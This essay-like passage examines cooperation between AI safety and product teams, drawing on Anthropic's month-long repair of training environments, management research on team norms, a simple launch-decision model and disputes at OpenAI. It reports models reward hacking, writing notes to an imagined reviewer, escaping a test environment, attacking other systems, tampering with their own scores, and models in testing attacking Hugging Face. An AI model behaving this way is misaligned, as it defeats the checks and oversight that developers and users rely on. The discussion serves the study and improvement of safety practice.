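In April 2026, Anthropic gave its teams the shared task of repairing its training environments over a month. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks inside an *environment*. A coding environment might contain a broken program and an automatic check that rewards the model for repairing it. If the check is flawed, the model may learn to pass it without repairing the program, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

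In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had started to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer.

By spring Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could check them. A person had to judge each environment the automated review flagged, and problems were piling up. Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained some models on their *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The company tries hard to avoid this because it might teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

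Anthropic therefore froze all changes to the environments it was using in training for about a month. The teams responsible for environment quality and monitoring rebuilt the underlying software. Meanwhile, the company asked the people who had built each environment to test and fix it. It also rebuilt its review process, though it does not say which team did that, and required every repaired environment to be certified again before use in training.

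During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty settings. It put them back only after they were fixed.

This division of work was sensible because an owner knows what a task is supposed to teach, so she can tell a strange but correct solution from a cheat, while monitoring staff see many environments and can recognise a trick that has appeared in others. The freeze also removed a common reason to put off repairs, because an owner who fixed an old environment did not fall behind a colleague who was adding new ones. Since an environment could not return to training without a certificate, its owner had a reason to finish the repair.

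The repairs were probably worthwhile. Anthropic later trained a separate model on 80 real environments where a model had cheated or could have cheated. In cybersecurity simulations, this model broke out of its closed test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own score. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. This experiment is evidence for the value of clean environments, but it does not measure how well the teams worked together.

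The 10% figure doesn't measure that either. Anthropic does not say how many problems the owners found and how many the monitoring teams found. It gives no comparable figure from before the freeze, so an outsider cannot tell whether people had started looking harder or the environments had got worse. The company also admits that some flawed environments still get through and reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings.

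Dividing a task can reduce contact between teams. Lowe's cricketers had to play in the same match, but an environment owner could have received a list of faults by message and spent the whole month fixing her own work without speaking to anyone on the monitoring team. That might be an efficient way to repair several hundred environments, but it is unlikely to build much trust.

Anthropic writes that its alignment training and reinforcement learning teams now work together to improve environments. It expects that working more closely with owners will make its warnings more accurate. It has not reported whether owners trust the warnings more than they did in March, or whether some resented losing a month.

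The company probably already has the records to check whether shared work produces lasting cooperation. It could count how often environment owners report a fault before the monitoring system finds it, how long they take to repair a flagged environment, and how often they dispute a warning and turn out to be right. It could also pick some owners at random to review their flagged environments with someone from the monitoring team, while the others get the same findings in writing. The most useful measurement would be whether owners who have doubts about a new environment tell anyone six months later, when the pairs no longer work together.

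## How differing team norms help or hurt cooperation

A *norm* is an unwritten rule about what a team expects of its members, and newcomers often discover one only by breaking it. For example, if nobody on a team admits a fault before the monitoring system finds it, an environment owner may keep doubts about her own work to herself, even though no manager made that a rule.

Safety and product teams are likely to differ in at least four norms. One is how far ahead people look, since a product manager plans for the next release while a safety researcher may worry about models that don't exist yet. Another is whether the burden of proof lies with those who want to delay a product, who must show it is dangerous, or with those who want to ship it, who must show it is safe. The teams may also differ in how openly they talk to outsiders, because many safety researchers come from universities and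 nonprofits, where people discuss unfinished work with colleagues elsewhere, while product staff learn to hide their plans from competitors. Finally, they may differ in how people voice dissent. One team may treat a critical memo to the whole department as routine, while another may see it as an attack on the boss.

### How departments read the same product

For *Interpretive Barriers to Successful Product Innovation in Large Firms* (1992), the management scholar Deborah Dougherty interviewed people who worked on 18 new products at five large firms. She found that each department had its own "thought world", with its own knowledge and its own sense of what mattered. Technical staff thought about what the product should be able to do, sales staff about particular customers and what they would complain about, manufacturing staff about whether the factory could make the product reliably, and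 planners about its place in the market.

Each department knew things that mattered to a new product, but people tended to think their own picture was complete, so they didn't ask what the others knew. The firms' usual routines also kept the departments apart. People working on the successful products broke with those routines and learned about customers and technology together.

Something similar could happen with the email assistant. The product manager might call it tested because 500 trial users liked it, while the safety engineer disagrees because nobody has tried to trick it into leaking a message. If the launch form only has a box marked "tested", they may not notice the disagreement until the assistant leaks somebody's private data.

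Dougherty's sample was small, and people may remember a successful project as more cooperative than it was. She also studied commercial success, so her work is better evidence about misunderstandings than about conflicts over harm.

*Three Cultures of Management* (1996), by the psychologist Edgar Schein, divides organisations into three occupational cultures. *Operators* run the service and expect surprises, so they rely on teamwork and each other's skill. *Engineers* design the system and prefer solutions that don't depend on people, because people make mistakes. *Executives* are responsible for finances and tend to see staff as a cost. If an AI assistant leaks an email, an engineer might propose an automatic filter, an operator might point out that customers will switch it off, and an executive might ask what each option costs.

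Schein thought that engineers and executives took many of their assumptions from their professions rather than their company, so a chief executive may understand a rival's chief executive better than her own support staff. Safety researchers also belong to a wider profession, which may be why they expect to talk to people outside the company. If Schein is right, a workshop won't remove these differences. He wanted each group to treat the others' assumptions as valid. He based the idea on his experience as a consultant and did not test it. Safety researchers also don't fit clearly into his scheme, since they often have an engineer's training and an operator's fear of surprises.

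### When both teams have the same evidence

Suppose the two teams understand each other perfectly and still disagree about launching the email assistant. Let *p* be the chance that launching now causes a serious leak, *L* the cost of that leak, and *c* the cost of delaying until engineers have fixed the fault. A team that wants the lowest expected cost delays the launch when

p × L > c

Both teams think *p* is 2% and *c* is 1 (the unit could be a million dollars). The safety team puts *L* at 200, so it expects a launch to cost 0.02 × 200 = 4 and wants to delay. The product team puts *L* at 20, so it expects a launch to cost only 0.4 and wants to ship.

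Dividing *c* by *L* gives each team's threshold, the chance of harm above which it would delay. The safety team's threshold is 0.5% and the product team's is 5%. They would agree about a fault with a 0.1% or a 10% chance of causing a leak, but they would argue about one with a chance between 0.5% and 5%.

Better information about *p* can end the argument even if the teams never agree on *L*. Suppose the 2% is an average over two possibilities. There is a one-in-four chance that the assistant has a real flaw, in which case *p* is 8%, and a three-in-four chance that the worrying result was a test error, in which case *p* is zero. Another test would reveal which is true. If the flaw is real, even the product team expects a larger loss from launching than from delaying (0.08 × 20 = 1.6), so both teams want to wait. If the result was an error, both want to ship.

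The teams will still disagree about whether the test is worth running. Without it, the safety team would delay, for a loss of 1. With it, the team would delay only one time in four, for an average loss of 0.25, so the test is worth up to 0.75 to that team. The product team would ship without the test and expect to lose 0.4, so it values the test at only 0.15. If the staff time and lost days needed for the test amount to a loss of 0.3, the safety team will ask for it and the product team will call it a waste. Teams that argue over one more week of testing can therefore be disagreeing about *L*.

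Some disagreements about *L* also come from missing facts. The safety team may not know that the first release will go to only fifty customers, and the product team may not know that a leak could expose customers' passwords as well as their messages. Sharing these facts in one meeting could change both teams' estimates.

Incentives are harder to deal with. Suppose everyone agrees that a leak would do 60 units of harm in total to the company and its customers, and that a delay would do 1. The product manager gets all the blame for a missed date, but several departments would share the blame for a leak, so she counts only a third of the leak's harm. The safety engineer gets the blame for a leak and hardly notices a delay.

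| | Cost of delay they count | Cost of a leak they count | They delay if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product manager | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Safety engineer | 0.3 | 60 | 0.5% |
| Company and customers together | 1 | 60 | 1.7% |

The thresholds are the same as before, but now neither side has a fact that would change the other's mind. The company would have to change what each person is responsible for. For example, it could count leaks as well as launch dates in the product manager's annual review, and ask the safety engineer to account for delays that turn out to be needless.

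A company could find out why the two sides disagree by asking each to write down *p*, *L* and *c* before they meet. If they differ on *p*, more testing may help. If they differ on *L*, they can compare reasons. If they write the same numbers and still recommend different things, the cause is probably incentives or values. People can skew their numbers to get the answer they want, so someone should later compare the estimates with what happened.

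The rule is also too simple for the worst harms. It assumes that a delay removes the danger, and that people can measure a catastrophe and a late launch in the same unit. Many people would refuse to accept a small chance of mass deaths whatever the benefit, and a fixed limit makes more sense for such risks than a calculation.

### What interviews with AI practitioners add

The 26 practitioners Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021) described both missing information and bad incentives. Many worked at companies that acted on problems such as unfair treatment mainly under outside pressure and judged staff by measures that left this work out.

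Sanna Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found that people hired to work on ethics struggled to get attention in companies organised around launches and numerical targets. Reorganisations kept breaking up the relationships these workers depended on. Those who raised a problem also took a personal risk, since colleagues might see them as obstructive.

The practitioners whom Deng and colleagues interviewed in 2023 coped in two main ways. In *bridging*, they explained fairness to colleagues in terms of a particular product and reconciled the measures that different professions used. This often went beyond their job descriptions, and one machine learning engineer wrote teaching materials for the team in their spare time. In *piggybacking*, they attached fairness work to something the company already required, such as a privacy assessment, or turned it into a number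 because engineers took numbers seriously.

Some feared that piggybacking would compromise their values in the long run. Another team's norms about evidence can also distort a concern. Deng and colleagues cite research by Michael Madaio and others, who found that practitioners often fell back on their usual measures of overall performance, which can hide poor results for a small group of users. The expert testers who doubted the GPT-4o update had a related problem because they had no number to support their doubts.

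These interviews mostly concern fairness and older systems, but they show that safety work was already competing with launch schedules before large groups of AI agents became a concern.

More recently, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI LEGO*, tried to fix the information problem with a shared tool. They first interviewed eight practitioners and found that technical staff rarely passed on their design choices in a form that others could examine. They then built a website where developers plan an AI system as a series of blocks, one for each stage of development. Designers and product managers review the blocks with a checklist for each stage, and a language model simulates different kinds of people whom the system might affect.

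Eighteen practitioners in six teams tried it. On average, they identified 195% more problematic design choices than with Google Docs and an existing worksheet for predicting harms. The harms they found were also more likely to occur, by 1.25 points at the median on a four-point scale.

This is encouraging, but the study had only six teams and the researchers were testing their own tool. Because AI LEGO combines blocks, checklists and simulated people, the overall result does not show which of them helped. Listing more possible harms also doesn't necessarily make a product safer, since the tool may help a product manager see a danger she had missed, but she might still prefer to launch on time.

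### Warnings that reviewers dismissed

Reviewers of flagged training environments at Anthropic repeatedly had to decide how much proof a warning needed. Anthropic found that they had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and so left flawed environments in training longer than they should have.

Anthropic doesn't say how often this happened, why, or which team the reviewers belonged to, so it isn't clear evidence of a conflict between teams. But a sensible person could make this mistake. Suppose a company has 1,000 environments, 100 of them flawed, and its monitor flags 90 of the flawed ones and 180 of the good ones. Two-thirds of the warnings are false, so a reviewer who dismissed them all without looking would usually be right, but would also put 90 flawed environments back into training.

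The rule about launches applies here too. If a warning has a one-in-three chance of being correct, skipping a proper check makes sense only if a flawed environment would be less than three times as bad as the effort of checking. The reviewer has to put in that effort right away, but a flawed environment may do its damage months later, in a model that somebody else has to repair.

Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, so anyone who wants to ignore one will need a stronger justification. It probably also needs more accurate warnings, which it hopes to get by working with environment owners. If the criteria become stricter but false alarms remain as common, reviewers may learn which phrases will get a dismissal accepted.

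### Trial and error at OpenAI

In autumn 2023, OpenAI briefly lost Altman as chief executive after he had clashed with Sutskever over how fast to develop products and how to limit their harms, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI creates committee to monitor safety of its artificial intelligence models* (2024). Sutskever was also the chief scientist of a company racing to build better models, so the dispute was not simply between safety staff and product staff.

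Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing, according to a New York Times investigation republished by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. The executives replied that the tests had to go as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees say that OpenAI added no security measures as a result.

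The executives had the information, so better communication would not have helped. They may have thought an accident was unlikely or would do little harm, or they may have cared more about the date. OpenAI's spokesperson told the newspaper that the company takes such reports seriously and has internal channels for them.

On 3 October 2026, The Atlantic published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", an essay by David Robinson, who had resigned after three and a half years at the company. Robinson had helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express. He wrote that "the time for trial and error is over" and objected to what OpenAI calls *iterative deployment*, which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear.

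Robinson wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, which have several layers of protection so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he saw his former colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices, but criticised the organisation's habits, saying it "sprints from one launch to the next".

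OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it has to slow down. There is evidence for the second claim. OpenAI had paused some training in August, and in the week of Robinson's essay it shelved the launch of another model that had failed the company's own safety tests.

Robinson and OpenAI could both be right. A company that pauses after an accident may be behaving responsibly, but it is still learning by trial and error. That is reasonable for faults that are small and reversible, as the sycophancy of GPT-4o mostly was, but not for a fault that could do great damage the first time. Trial and error also failed to protect Hugging Face, because the models that attacked the company were still in testing.

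Anthropic's experience supports Robinson's point about layers. The company admitted that before its own July incidents, its evaluations had relied largely on one defence, the correct configuration of the test environment. When someone left internet access open, there were few other safeguards.

The comparison with nuclear power is limited because engineers understand a reactor's physics well and change its design slowly, while the developers of a new AI model often learn what it can do only by using it. AI companies can adopt the nuclear industry's practice of building several layers of defence, but they can't learn from it which failures to expect.

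California's lawsuit may eventually provide better evidence about OpenAI's norms. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite signs that its safeguards were too weak. If that is true, an unwritten norm of speed overrode the written rules. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singles the company out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

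### Whether people feel safe to object

Differences between teams do little good if nobody mentions them. The organisational researcher Amy Edmondson studied this in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), which defines *psychological safety* as a team's shared belief that its members can take risks with each other, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a plan, without embarrassment or punishment. A team with a lot of it may still argue constantly, since psychological safety doesn't require everyone to be nice.

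Edmondson surveyed and observed 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Members of teams with more psychological safety were more likely to ask for help, seek feedback and talk about errors. Teams that did these things also received higher performance ratings from the people who used their work. A team's confidence in its own ability mattered less for learning once she accounted for psychological safety.

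The study found correlations in one company, so success may also have made people feel safer. It measured what people would say to their own teammates, but a safety researcher may speak freely to teammates and say nothing to a vice president who wants to launch soon.

The norms on dissent and on openness with outsiders came into conflict when OpenAI dismissed three alignment and safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni in particular wanted companies to preserve the chain of thought, which lets people check what a model is doing.

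The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face attack with Greenblatt's help. Glaese wanted to keep outsiders away from OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little.

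On 1 September, The Information published a story about Astra's supposed internal design, and OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Greenblatt. A week later the company fired them.

OpenAI says the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Its statement of 9 October, which The Indian Express (2026) reproduces, adds that the investigation found a significant breach of trust beyond what they had described. The company says it did not fire them for raising safety concerns and has never fired anyone for doing so. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for firing them.

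The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company or leaking to The Information, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and he says "talking to METR was my job". Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

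Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She had once been given access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it herself. OpenAI later told the Journal that the access itself was not a problem, which makes the reason for her dismissal harder to understand.

Later events have not settled who is right. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked him to explain by 13 November what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. OpenAI had said in its October statement that a public back and forth would not be productive. The researchers had feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse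 to stop working with METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November, but with narrower access than Altman had promised.

An outsider therefore can't say whether OpenAI punished dissent or dealt with a real breach. But psychological safety depends on what the remaining staff believe, and they may know little more than the public does. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that if conduct that was normal last month is now a reason for dismissal, everyone "is left guessing where the line is". They also point out that OpenAI was writing its policies on the Hugging Face investigation during it. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside groups.

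That is second-hand evidence from someone with a grievance. OpenAI says its staff debate safety every day, often in highly critical terms, and there are signs of this. According to the researchers' own letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for a slower pace of development, though they signed it before the dismissals.

OpenAI's history gives cautious employees some reason to worry. In April 2024 it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that he disputed this, saying he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. A month later, as The Irish Times reported, OpenAI dropped a policy that had let it cancel the shares of former employees who criticised the company.

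A company has to protect its secrets, and Edmondson's work doesn't imply that it should keep someone who leaks them. A leaker also damages trust, because colleagues become careful about what they say in front of each other. But if OpenAI had good grounds, it could have protected both its secrets and its staff's willingness to speak by giving the three a written reason and telling everyone else which rule applied. It might also have let a board member who wasn't involved in the dispute review the evidence and tell employees whether it supported the decision.

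OpenAI could also measure the effect by asking employees anonymously, every few months, whether they would report a fault that might delay a launch, and comparing the answers by team. Counting reports of safety problems would be less reliable. In an earlier study of hospitals, Edmondson found that the better-led nursing teams recorded more medication errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to admit them. A fall in reports at OpenAI after October could likewise mean that employees had become less willing to report problems.

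### Which norms to share

The argument for common norms is strongest where differences only cause misunderstanding. Two teams gain nothing from meaning different things by "tested". They also gain nothing from having different customs for how to raise an objection and whom to tell, because an engineer who follows her own team's custom may offend the other team without getting her point across.

Differences in judgement are more useful. If the safety team adopted the product team's threshold of 5%, it would stop reporting faults with a 2% or 3% chance of causing a leak. The executive would never hear of these faults, even though she should delay the launch for them under the company's own threshold of 1.7%. A second team that looks at the same evidence with the same habits mostly repeats the first team's work. Lawrence and Lorsch found that the best plastics firms kept their departments' outlooks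 very different, though none of those departments was responsible for stopping a product.

A safety team can also be too cautious to be useful. If it objects to every fault above 0.5%, the executive will hear many objections that she should overrule, and she may eventually treat every objection the way Anthropic's reviewers treated some of their flags. The team can partly avoid this by reporting the chance and size of a harm along with its recommendation. She learns much more from "We found a 2% chance of a leak that would cost 60" than from "we advise against launch".

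The person who decides whether to ship still needs a threshold separate from either team's, and the company should choose it before anyone knows which product it will delay. This gives supporters of common norms a single standard for the decision, but the teams can still look for different problems and disagree about how serious they are. The greater danger is that executives, who also want to ship, will choose a threshold close to the product team's and call it a compromise. Outside evaluators or a board committee could at least ask them to explain their choice.

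Teams need a common written rule for openness with outsiders more than for the other norms, because a wrong guess can end a career or expose a secret. Anthropic's rule for METR, described in the Hindustan Times, is a reasonable start because it specifies what employees should not share. A fuller rule would also specify which messaging apps people may use and who answers questions the same day, since an investigator's request can't wait a month for the legal department. The company should also promise that nobody will lose their job for following the rule, even if it later changes the rule.
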